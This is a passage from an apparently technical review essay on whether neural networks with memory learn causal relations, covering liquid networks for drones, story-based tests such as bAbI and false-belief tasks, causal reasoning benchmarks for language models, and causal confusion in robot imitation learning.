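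These are impressive results for small networks, but they don't show why the liquid networks did better. Daniela Rus, the senior researcher, credited the "causal underpinnings" of the method. Alessio Lomuscio, an AI safety researcher at Imperial College London who commented on the work, called the performance remarkable but said other experiments should confirm it.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers gives a strong reason to doubt the causal explanation. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained drones in simulation to approach a colored target, then turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. Two of their liquid networks had the same design and learned from the same flights, one at three images per second and the other at nine. On a simulated course of 100 targets, flown at three images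 per second, the first network passed 83.4 targets on average, the second 2.3 and the LSTM 1.4. Color caused the turn in both training sets, so if the equation were enough for a network to learn the causes, the sampling rate should not have mattered this much.

On a real drone indoors, the most successful liquid network completed 75% of its runs and the LSTM completed 12.5%. Outdoors, they completed 50% and none. But this liquid network had trained on images at varying intervals, while the LSTM had trained on three images per second. A liquid network trained on the same data as the LSTM completed 55% of its indoor runs, which is still a large advantage. The LSTM was also about 25 times bigger, so it may have memorized the training scenes more easily.

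### Timing as a simpler explanation

Liquid networks have another advantage, unrelated to causes. Their equation can account for the time since the last input. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, examined this with a drone that avoids obstacles using laser distance measurements. They trained several networks at 30 updates per second and tested each in 20 simulated flights per condition. At that rate, with fresh measurements at every update, the LSTM and all the liquid networks succeeded every time. When measurements arrived only at every fifth update, the LSTM succeeded 11 times and the researchers' liquid design 18 times.

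At five updates per second, the liquid design succeeded 12 times and the LSTM never did. When the researchers made the liquid network assume that every interval was as short as in training, its successes fell from 12 to five. This intervention changed one part of the network, and it shows that knowing the elapsed time accounts for much of the advantage in this test. A useful further comparison would be an LSTM that also received the elapsed time. The obstacles in this test stood still, and Huang and colleagues report that success drops substantially when obstacles move fast, because the network has little ability to anticipate them.

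Other recent comparisons don't test causation either. The case studies by Zong and colleagues involve predicting human movement, fading waves and the condition of intensive-care patients. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) covers pattern recognition in sequences. A network can do well at any of these tasks by learning reliable correlations. A direct test would train liquid networks and LSTMs on a system with known causes and a hidden confounder, then compare their predictions with what happens when an experimenter sets one of the variables.

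### Adding more recurrent memory

The size of a network's memory might affect whether it learns causes, even if the memory's form doesn't guarantee it. Kim (2026), in *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task*, tested this with LSTMs in a small maze. Each network saw only the squares around it and had to reach one goal, then a different one after a switch partway through. A signal indicated the current goal, but the networks in the memory test didn't receive it. They had to track the switch in their state, which had 32 numbers plus 8, 16, 32 or 64 extra ones.

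Kim trained ten networks of each memory size. As memory increased, the number that reached both goals was 4, 9, 6 and 8 in the harder version of the task, and 8, 10, 10 and 10 in the easier version. More memory didn't steadily improve the results, although the drop from 9 to 6 may be chance with so few networks. Networks that received the signal as an input succeeded in all 20 cases without any extra memory. Similarly, in the lamp and bell example, recording the timer helped but recording more minutes did not.

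Kim also tried a design that leaves the signal out of the recurrent update and uses it to adjust the state afterward. It succeeded in 9 of 10 cases on the easier version and 7 of 10 on the harder one. Kim calls this adjustment an intervention, but it acts on the network's own state and gives no information about causes in the maze. The switch also came at the same step in every episode of a given version, so a network could succeed by learning when to change goals without learning what the change depended on. In Kim's preliminary checks with new switch times, the networks' skill carried over only partially.

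## Causes in stories and in text

The networks discussed so far had to find causes in trials, images or sensor readings. In a story, the events are already named, so a network doesn't have to recognize them. But it can be right about a cause in a story for several reasons. For example, a story might read: "On Monday, Omar props the freezer door open. On Tuesday, Omar mops the kitchen floor. On Wednesday, there is a puddle on the kitchen floor."

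A network can answer what Omar did on Tuesday just by retrieving an earlier event. To explain the puddle, it has to retrieve the event that caused it. Similarity is a poor guide to that event, because the sentence about mopping shares the words "kitchen floor" with the sentence about the puddle, and the sentence about the freezer doesn't. The story doesn't say that ice melted because the door was open, so the network can't just look the answer up. It also has to infer the causal relation, either from what it learned about freezers in training or from other evidence in the text. A test of retrieval is easy to mistake for a test of this kind of inference.

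### The bAbI stories

For several years, researchers judged networks with an explicit memory mainly by the bAbI tasks. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced these 20 sets of simple computer-generated stories with questions. Each set tests one skill that a system would need before it could hold a conversation, such as chaining facts, induction or deduction. In a typical story, Mary gets the milk, John moves to the bedroom, Sandra goes back to the kitchen, and Mary travels to the hallway. The question is where the milk is. To answer that it is in the hallway, a system has to combine two facts, that Mary has the milk and that she moved to the hallway. It also needs a small piece of causal knowledge, that an object moves with the person carrying it.

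The memory network that Weston and colleagues tested solved some of the tasks. In *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) reported a network with 20 memory slots that solved every task, meaning its error was at most 5% on each. They trained it ten times per task and kept the run that did best on separate validation data.

But some of the tasks can be solved without the skill they are meant to test. In the story about the milk, "name the last place mentioned" also gives the hallway, and a network can follow that rule without reading the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked for such shortcuts by training some models on only the question and others on only the passage. On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, models that never saw the question were right more than half the time, and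 sometimes they did as well as the model given both. Guessing would get about half the answers right on the few yes-or-no tasks, but fewer on questions about where something is.

Kaushik and Lipton found a different weakness in the Children's Book Test, which gives a model 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. Models did about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all 20, so a network with a large memory could do well without using most of what it had stored. Two other popular collections, SQuAD and CNN, were less open to such shortcuts. This shortcut works within a single story, unlike the problem behind Banino and colleagues' doubts about bAbI, which was material that recurs between training and test.

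### Sally, Anne and the milk

The bAbI story states what caused the milk to move. *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) uses stories in which the cause of an action is a belief that the text doesn't mention. It adapts a test that psychologists give to children. Sally puts the milk in the pantry and leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk to the fridge, and Sally returns. Most three-year-olds expect Sally to look in the fridge, where the milk is. Most older children choose the pantry, because Sally didn't see Anne move the milk. In a companion "true-belief" story, Sally stays and sees Anne move it, so the right answer is the fridge.

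The researchers gave these tests to the end-to-end memory network, which solves most of the bAbI tasks. They trained it on three kinds of stories. The first kind stated what Sally believed, followed by a question about where she searched. The second described the events, followed by a question about what she believed. The third, like the test, described only the events, followed by a question about where she searched.

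A network trained only on stated beliefs passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief test. A three-year-old who always names the milk's real location would do the opposite. Grant and colleagues traced the result to a shortcut. The network seems to have learned to find the sentence that contains both Sally and a container. In both tests, that is the sentence in which Sally puts the milk in the pantry, but "pantry" is the right answer only in the false-belief test. If the network had been given only that test, which is the famous one, it would have appeared to understand beliefs.

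The network still failed both tests after training on both kinds of story, although a network that had learned how events lead to beliefs and how beliefs lead to searches could in principle combine the two. Even when it trained on the same kind of story as the tests, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, its median accuracy was only about 55% on each test. Each test story names two containers, so guessing between them would give 50%.

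Grant and colleagues then gave the network a separate memory for each character, plus one for an observer who sees everything. They labeled every sentence with the characters who witnessed it, and each character's memory received only the sentences that character had witnessed. The network still had to learn which memory to read from. It became more accurate under every kind of training, and it was nearly perfect after training on all three kinds of story together. In false-belief stories, it read mainly from Sally's memory.

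However, the labels already supplied much of the causal information. People believe what they have seen, and the researchers built that rule into the memory by deciding what went into Sally's copy of the story. They acknowledge that a system would normally have to work out from context who saw what. As with the timer beside the lamp and the bell, the problem became easy once the right information was added, after more examples without it had failed to help.

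In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) studied a memory network whose results on a related set of questions seemed to contradict each other. They examined which stored sentences received the most attention and concluded that answering correctly was a matter of classifying the task. A network that recognizes the type of story can learn where the answer usually appears in stories of that type. According to Burns and colleagues, this explains both the network's failures and how well it adapts to new training conditions.

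A story of a type that wasn't in training would expose such a rule. Suppose Sally leaves the kitchen but comes back before Anne moves the milk:

| Rule | Sally stays and sees the move | Sally is away during the move | Sally leaves but returns before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Fridge | Pantry | Fridge |
| Find the sentence with Sally and a container | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
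| If Sally leaves, name the first container; otherwise the second | Fridge | Pantry | Pantry |
| Name the last container in Sally's own memory | Fridge | Pantry | Fridge |

The rule that classifies stories by whether Sally leaves gets both original tests right without any notion of belief. Only the story in the last column separates it from the rule that uses Sally's own memory. Adding that story is an intervention on the order of events that keeps the characters, objects and most of the words the same.

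### A network that watches television

Template stories are short and artificial, and a network can learn the template. In *A neural network with episodic memory learns causal relationships between narrative events*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) used an episode of a television series instead. They trained a recurrent network to predict upcoming scenes and gave it no information about which events caused which. Any causal links in its memory would therefore have come from learning to predict, which makes this the most direct test so far of the hope that a network with memory can learn causes through prediction.

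The network has an episodic memory buffer, which stores separate past scenes. At every step, it turns the current scene into a key and a value and stores both. It then retrieves past values by comparing keys, combines them with its representation of the current scene, and predicts what comes next. *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* describes an earlier design that also joined a recurrent network to an episodic store and trained the whole system to predict the next state of its surroundings. That design had an additional gate for the episodic memory.

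Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, point out that classical models in psychology and neuroscience retrieve whichever stored pattern is most similar to the cue. These models use the same pattern to store an event and to find it again, although storage and retrieval have different requirements. In Omar's kitchen, such a memory would retrieve the mopping when cued with the puddle. If the keys are separate from the stored content, training can give the puddle and the open freezer similar keys even though the scenes look nothing alike.

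Song and colleagues report that the network learned to retrieve memories in ways that simple similarity can't explain. It also came to represent causally related events with patterns more similar than the events' appearance or meaning would predict. The memories it retrieved resembled those people retrieved while watching the same episode.

The researchers compared the network with the brain in two ways. The hippocampus, a region important for remembering events, is thought to store similar events as distinct patterns and to recover a whole memory from a fragment, and the network did both. The researchers also used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to test whether events that evoke similar activity in people have similar representations in the network. The match was closer for this network than for a comparison network without the buffer.

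These findings make the network a plausible model of human memory. They are less conclusive about whether the network learned causes, because events in the same subplot tend to cause one another but also share characters, goals and a place in the rhythm of the episode. A network that learned only which scenes belong to the same subplot would still retrieve many true causes. It would also predict well, since the next scene often continues the subplot. Correcting for appearance and meaning removes only the part of this overlap that the chosen measures capture. Granger's test has the same limitation, because it corrects only for the recorded time series.

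The network's agreement with people is also a correlation. *Cortical reinstatement of causally related events sparks narrative insights by updating neural representation patterns* shows that human recall is partly causal. In that study, which Song also led, people watched a television episode with its scenes out of order and pressed a button whenever they understood something new. More than 40% of these insights involved remembering an earlier event that was causally related to the current one, and people explained the rest in other ways. A network could therefore resemble people because it retrieves causes as they do, or because it shares their other habits of recall. The network was closer to the brain data with the buffer than without it, but the buffer might have this effect by supplying context of any kind. Replacing the stored scenes with others, as Tiwari and colleagues did with video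 models, would show how much their content matters.

An unaltered episode also has no version in which the cause is missing. Omar's door is open and the puddle appears, once, so the episode alone can't show whether the open door caused the puddle. To test this, a researcher could film the freezer scene again with the same actor, clothes and lighting, but with Omar closing the door. A network that had learned the causal link should then predict a dry floor on Wednesday. If the puddle appears anyway, the network should give the freezer scene less weight and give more weight to other possible causes. A network that retrieves the scene because it belongs to the same subplot would retrieve it just as strongly as before.

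A second altered version would leave the door open and change things that don't affect the puddle, such as Omar's shirt or the color of the walls. Retrieval and prediction should then stay the same. Both versions are necessary, because a network that reacts to any change would pass the first test.

### Reciting causal facts

A large language model would probably blame the freezer. Its training text contains many remarks about freezers, melting ice and wet floors, so it could give the right answer without working anything out from the story. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) develop this into a general criticism in *Causal Parrots*. People write down causal facts, so a model that learns which words go together also learns sentences such as "smoking causes cancer" and can repeat them when asked. They argue that the model has learned a correlation among statements about causes, and that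 it can give correct causal answers without a causal model of the things themselves.

The answers can be correct even if their argument is right. Researchers had to establish that smoking causes cancer, mainly by comparing the health of smokers and nonsmokers, before textbooks could include it. Text can also contain the results of experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out. Reciting an established result is often the best way to answer a causal question, for people as well. The criticism matters when the answer isn't in the training text, or when the case differs from the usual one.

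A model recites causal facts from its weights, which don't change while it reads, so a correct answer about Omar's puddle is weak evidence that the model used the story or that memory contributed anything. Changing the story would also help test this. Suppose it says that the freezer was empty, dry and unplugged, and that the bucket Omar left on the kitchen floor has a crack. A model that recites the usual explanation will still give the freezer as the cause, while one that reasons from the text in its context window will give the bucket.

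### Puzzles with letters and invented words

Two benchmarks from 2023 more systematically prevent models from relying on familiar facts. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 puzzles. Each describes a closed system of variables with names like A, B and C, so knowing about freezers or cigarettes doesn't help. The puzzle lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim about them must be true.

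Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If A affected C and C affected B, or if C were a common cause of both, A and B would also correlate. So A and B must both cause C, which makes C a collider, and "A causes C" must be true. Now suppose that all three correlate, but A and B are independent among cases with the same value of C. A chain in either direction or a common cause would produce this pattern, so "A causes C" doesn't follow.

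The answers depend on the system being closed, with no hidden variables. Otherwise, one hidden variable could link A with C and another could link B with C, producing the first pattern even though neither A nor B causes anything. There must also be no loops and no influences that exactly cancel out. Corr2Cause therefore tests whether a model can draw the right conclusion once it has these assumptions, which a record alone doesn't supply, according to the causal hierarchy theorem.

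Language models did badly at first. Jin, Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100, where a high score requires accepting most of the true claims and few of the false ones. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with about 20 for random guessing. Extra training on the puzzles brought some smaller models above 90, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the sentences. Those models had evidently learned to rely on the puzzles' wording, much as Grant and colleagues' network had learned where to find the container.

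CLadder (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a set of roughly 10,000 questions named after Pearl's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Each question includes a description in words of what affects what and some probabilities, and a program has calculated the exact answer. The version of the lamp and bell with a recorded timer would fit this format. A model would be told that the timer affects both the lamp and the bell, receive the probabilities, and have to say whether switching on the lamp makes the bell more likely to ring. The right answer is no, even though the bell rings more often after a flash.

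The researchers wrote some questions with relations that contradict common sense and others with invented words, to test how far models rely on stored knowledge. GPT-4 answered 62% of all the yes-or-no questions correctly, while guessing would get about 50%. Its score was less than two points lower on questions that contradict common sense than on ordinary ones, so most of its correct answers here can't have come from reciting familiar facts. A prompt that led it through the stages of the calculation, from drawing the causal diagram to working out the number, raised its score to 70%.

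Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, ran Corr2Cause on OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and found large gains over earlier models. Splitting the problem into stages raised the score further, to nearly three times that of conventional methods. The model first works out which variables are directly linked, then finds the colliders, then settles the directions of the other links where it can, and finally judges the claim. GPT-5's results in 2026 on the blicket task in text, where it had to choose its own trials as well as interpret them, also suggest that newer models are better at causal reasoning.

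A model that scored well on these puzzles would have solved only part of the original problem. Corr2Cause gives the model a complete list of correlations, and CLadder supplies the causal diagram, so the model only has to deduce the answer. Language models have become much better at deduction. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes both an influential paper by Apple researchers, which found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple problems, and the gold medals that such models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. A model that can do this should be able to solve a puzzle with three variables. But a system that learns from its own history must also decide which variables matter, notice which of them it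 hasn't recorded, and judge whether its records show interventions or only observations.

### Findings that expire

Most of the failures in this section come from networks that nobody uses anymore, and even the results for GPT-4 are three years old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how much that matters by repeating the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

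| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Errors in counting letters, fabricated citations, missing facts in the middle of a long context |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with two-hop questions, the "reversal curse" |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, random numbers that aren't evenly spread |

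Several weaknesses of language models concern memory. Du warns that models recall the middle of a long context window less reliably, but this weakness has largely disappeared in newer models, at least in the form that Queen and Zou tested. Models still have some trouble with two-hop questions, which require them to combine two facts, as the story about Mary and the milk does. In the reversal curse, a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B. This limitation affects facts stored in the weights, and so the sort of recitation that Zečević and colleagues had in mind.

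Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Across all topics, the expired findings were mostly failures of ability, as are low scores on Corr2Cause and CLadder. The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. A finding can also expire on average while the effect stays strong in some models, so anyone who relies on a particular model still has to test it.

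Publication delays make the problem worse. Turner (2026), in a commentary on *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with generative AI but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The arguments about what a test can show still apply to newer models. Kaushik and Lipton's check, which leaves out part of the input to see whether the score falls, works on any model, and so does changing when Sally comes back. A newer model's high score needs such checks too, because the bAbI stories, Corr2Cause and CLadder have been public for years and may be in its training text. A convincing retest would use newly written puzzles with different names and wording, including stories in which the familiar cause is the wrong one.

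## When remembering the past makes imitation worse

When a robot misreads its own past, it acts on the mistake, and the result becomes part of what it remembers next. A model that answers questions about a story doesn't have this problem, because a wrong answer doesn't change the story. This feedback matters most for robots that learn by imitating recordings of an expert, like the drones that copied a pilot. Researchers call the network that chooses such a robot's actions a policy.

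Several research teams found that policies with a history did worse than policies that had only the current image. Memory ought to have helped, because a single camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving or how many spoonfuls of sugar are already in the cup.

### Repeating the last action

Suppose an expert driver either brakes or accelerates in each video frame and switches once in every 20 frames. A rule that repeats the driver's last action is right 95% of the time, but it misses every switch. A rule based on the traffic light, with the light's color detected wrongly in one frame out of ten, is right 90% of the time. Training therefore favors the repeating rule, which also scores higher in any test on held-out recordings.

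On the road, the rule that follows the light drives jerkily but stops and starts at roughly the right times. The rule that repeats the last action never changes what the car does, so a car that begins at a red light stays there. This failure is hard to see in the recordings because the last action there is always the human driver's. When the driver switches actions, the rule is wrong for one frame and then right again. In a rollout, the network's memory fills with its own actions instead, so nothing corrects the mistake.

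A network could learn to combine the two rules. But once it has learned to repeat, only one frame in 20 still provides a strong training signal for using the light.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described the general problem, causal confusion, in which a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the expert's actions. In the paper's example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, although braking is what turns the light on. Covering the dashboard forces the network to rely on the road. The light is in effect a very small memory, since it shows what the driver was doing a moment ago.

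Their most informative figures come from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It compared two networks that differed only in that one also received the car's recent positions. That network predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had about twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because a network that has memorized its training examples does worse on held-out recordings. The drone experiments with liquid networks showed a similar mismatch between how well networks imitated recordings and how well they flew.

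Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many of these failures to the imitator copying the expert's previous action. They expect this copying when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observation history reveals them. Two successive images can be enough to reveal an action, since they show whether the car has moved.

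To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated tasks. For a walking figure, the error in predicting the copycat's actions was less than a fifth of the error in predicting the expert's. The figure kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over.

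History still did more good than harm in these tasks. The policies received joint positions but no speeds, and in five of the six tasks, those given two successive frames earned more reward than those given one. Copying limited this gain. Wen and colleagues reduced copying by training a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to prevent this. They let the features keep whatever information the previous action shared with the next one, because the policy needs it, but limited how much information the features could carry overall. The walking figure's average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. However, the researchers already knew which correlation to remove, so the policy didn't have to discover it.

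### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A policy can go wrong even if it has learned the expert's behavior perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

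The network correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If it then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. With a for the choice of box:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

The expert's knowledge is a confounder, like the hidden timer behind the lamp and the bell. It links the expert's choice to the contents of the box, but the network's own choice has no such link.

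In a longer task, this error can outweigh real evidence. Suppose that the expert taps the box with the prize 95% of the time, and that a tap produces a croak with probability 0.8 if the frog is inside and 0.2 otherwise. The network taps box 1 at random and hears a croak. The chance that box 1 contains the prize is now 0.2. But if the network interprets its own tap as it would the expert's, it gets:

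(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

So it sticks with box 1 even though it has just heard the frog. A chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu can make the same mistake if it later treats its own guess as evidence about the menu. Language agents that reuse their own records run a similar risk.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating past observations as evidence and past actions as interventions. In the calculation above, this means dropping the factors 0.95 and 0.05 and keeping only the evidence from the croak. A system can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. To do this, it needs to know the causal structure, including what influenced the expert, which it can't get from a record of actions and outcomes alone. The problem disappears if the network can see everything the expert used to decide, because its own choice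 then adds no information.

### Tasks that require memory

Newer robot policies don't necessarily copy their previous actions. Many are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each action in a rollout predicted the next. Older policies were more predictable than the expert, as Wen and colleagues had found. Diffusion policies scored roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert, so they weren't copying. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies make too little use of past actions, though some of the difference could also come from the randomness in how a diffusion policy generates its actions.

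Their memory can still fail in other ways. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP* (short for Big Picture Policies), studied diffusion policies on simulated tasks that can't be solved reliably without memory. In one task, the robot has to drop exactly two lemons into a bowl and then press a button, but each lemon becomes invisible once in the bowl. In another, it has to enter the password 1112134 on buttons that change places from trial to trial. After pressing 1, it may need 1, 2 or 3 next, so remembering the last digit isn't enough. A third task uses varying four-digit passwords.

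The researchers compared policies that received only the current image with policies that also received four or five earlier ones. An "oracle" policy received the correct count of lemons or button presses instead of a history. The policies with a history avoided the collapse that earlier work had reported, but they still performed much worse than the oracle.

They avoided it partly because they predicted 50 actions at a time. In the driving example, repeating the last action is right 95% of the time for the next frame. If the switches come exactly 20 frames apart, it is right on average for only 72.5% of the next ten frames and 47.5% of the next 20. A policy that has to predict a long sequence therefore gains less from copying and more from working out what stage the task has reached.

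Mark and colleagues tested this by training a probe to read the number of pressed buttons from a policy's features. The probe worked well on expert recordings. On rollouts, its error grew by a factor of 7.2 for a policy trained to predict ten actions at a time, but only 2.9 for one trained to predict 50. Predicting shorter sequences also hurt policies with a history much more than it hurt the oracle. The policy trained to predict 50 actions still did much better than the one trained to predict ten when it carried out only ten before predicting again, so the benefit came mostly from what it learned in training.

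### Training on the right answer

If the problem is that the policy doesn't keep track of how many buttons the robot has pressed, the obvious remedy is to train it to do so. Mark and colleagues did this for the seven-digit password. In addition to the usual training, they trained the image-processing part of the network to output the number of buttons pressed so far, and they supplied the correct number each time.

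Its reports became more accurate on expert recordings it had not seen, but their accuracy on the policy's own rollouts fell from 86% to 18%. Guessing among the seven possible counts would get about 14%. The share of buttons the robot pressed in the correct order fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

Correct labels can do this because a label specifies only the answer, and the network can use any cue that predicts it. In smooth expert recordings, the pace of the arm or the path it has taken might also reveal the count. If such a cue always agrees with the count, the recordings can't distinguish the two, just as no record could distinguish a lamp from a timer that always matched it. When the robot hesitates or misses a button on a rollout, the cue gives the wrong count. That leads to a wrong press, which makes the history even less like the recordings.

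The network received the exact variable that should determine the next action, but it still learned to infer that variable from something unreliable. This is a serious problem for the idea that a network with memory will learn causes as long as it stores the right information.

### Too few kinds of history

Mark and colleagues conclude that the training data covered too few kinds of history. Suppose a task has ten moments that can each go one of two ways, such as a grasp that holds or slips. The task then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and each additional moment doubles that number. A few hundred demonstrations by skilled operators cover only a small part of them, and mistakes followed by recoveries are especially rare.

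On this diagnosis, the problem is in the recordings rather than the architecture, because a network that couldn't store or compute the count would have failed on the expert recordings too. More varied demonstrations would supply the missing histories, which a better memory module could not do. Still, the test with the correct count covered one task and one type of network, and another type might learn a more reliable rule from the same recordings. Design did affect performance in the study, where freezing the image-processing part after training it on single images lowered the password score from 55.5% to 43.5%.

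Adding data tests the diagnosis more directly. When a real robot had to swap the mug in a coffee machine, more demonstrations at first made the policy with a full history worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the researchers' own method. Wen and colleagues' comparison also supports the diagnosis. It included DAgger, an older method in which the expert says what to do in situations the policy has got itself into. These answers supply the histories that ordinary demonstrations lack. With 100 answers the walking figure scored 701, and with 1,000 it scored 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428.

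In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies with different architectures and amounts of data. A transformer design from earlier work often failed badly with long histories. A convolutional design that used attention to look up past moments performed much better, though the gap between designs narrowed as the data increased. The team suggests that earlier researchers blamed long histories for poor results partly because they had used an unsuitable design.

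In one of their tasks, the robot pushes a block to the center of a table, moves away, and then pushes the block back to the side it came from. Policies with a long history did better than those with a short one when trained on the usual amount of data, but worse when trained on half as much, even though the task can't be solved reliably without memory. These results agree with Mark and colleagues' diagnosis.

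Agarwal and colleagues think the damage is mainly to the robot's manual skill, because policies that managed to push the block to the center and back usually chose the correct side. But this tests memory only in runs where the pushing went well, which are probably the runs most similar to the demonstrations. Mark and colleagues found that the policy lost count in runs that differed from the demonstrations. Both could be true, since pushing badly creates an unfamiliar history, and misreading that history may make the robot push badly.

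### Choosing what to keep

Mark and colleagues' remedy, BPP, replaces the full history with a few key frames, such as the moment the robot picks up a mug. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, checks the robot's camera once a second for the relevant event. The policy then receives the current image and the key frames found so far. If the robot misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful into the cup, the failed attempts add no key frames, so the history looks like that of an expert who succeeded on the first try.

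On real robots, they compared it with a policy that used only the current image, one with past images at regular intervals, and one with past-token prediction, Torne and colleagues' method. The scores are in percent:

| Task | Current image | Regular history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
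| Swap the mug in a coffee machine | 0 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5 | 21 | 52 | 56 |

A regular history was worse than none for the drawers and the marshmallows. The robot sometimes made the dropping motion over the bowl with an empty hand, as if replaying a demonstration. BPP did best on every task, but there were few trials. Its 33.3% for the drawers means six successes in 18 attempts. The puzzle scores show the average share of the task completed, and BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle only twice in 18 attempts. Agarwal and colleagues achieved a high success rate on their own version of the marshmallow task with a full history and only 100 demonstrations, so key frames aren't always necessary.

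Past-token prediction trains the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, so that it has to retain information about the past actions. This is almost the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy, which removes that information from the policy's features. The robot can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what it actually did. Torne and colleagues report that the method tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories. The two remedies can both be right because they address opposite faults.

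Remembering actions helps only if they reveal the state of the task. They do in the puzzle, where the arm's path shows which pieces the robot has moved. But in the search for the keys, the arm pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the keys. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the prediction itself. Torne and colleagues froze the image-processing part of their policies to save computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that this contributed to the success, but freezing did harm in Mark and colleagues' password task.

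A simpler remedy, from Agarwal and colleagues, is to vary the length of the history during training. Training on some short histories makes it harder for the policy to depend on accidental details of longer ones. With limited data, this made policies 1.25 to 2 times as successful as their best ordinary policies with long histories, depending on the task.

*Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models only during training. One model marks the important events in each demonstration, and another points to the relevant objects. A separate network learns to compress the whole history into a short list of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct the marked parts of the images. The policy acts on this summary, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a vision-language model.

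Across three simulated tasks and one real one, these policies succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the researchers' own version of the key-frame method. Planning the next actions took about 49 milliseconds instead of 200. Remembering more was not the main reason for the higher success rate. In two of the simulated tasks, every failure of the key-frame policy was an error of movement, such as missing a drawer's handle. Even perfectly timed key frames didn't make that policy fully reliable, but varying their timing slightly during training helped. The policy had apparently learned another shortcut, relying on exactly when the frames arrived.

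One of the simulated tasks comes close to learning from a remembered experiment. The robot lifts a bar by the middle, sees which way it tilts, and then has to grip it where it will balance. The first lift is always the same, so it is an intervention whose result depends on where the weight is. Workspace policies found the balance point in about nine of ten trials. However, the bar had only three possible centers of mass, and all the demonstrations used the same strategy, so the policy could have just learned which grip goes with each of three tilts.

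### Whose judgment of relevance

Key frames and learned summaries make policies more reliable, but that doesn't mean a policy has discovered what matters. In BPP, people decided which events were relevant to each task and wrote a question about them, and the vision-language model only had to recognize those events. Dashora and colleagues also wrote the questions for each task themselves. The policy still has to learn what to do with the selected frames, such as to press the button after two handfuls. Grant and colleagues made a similar judgment about what was relevant when they labeled which characters had witnessed each sentence.

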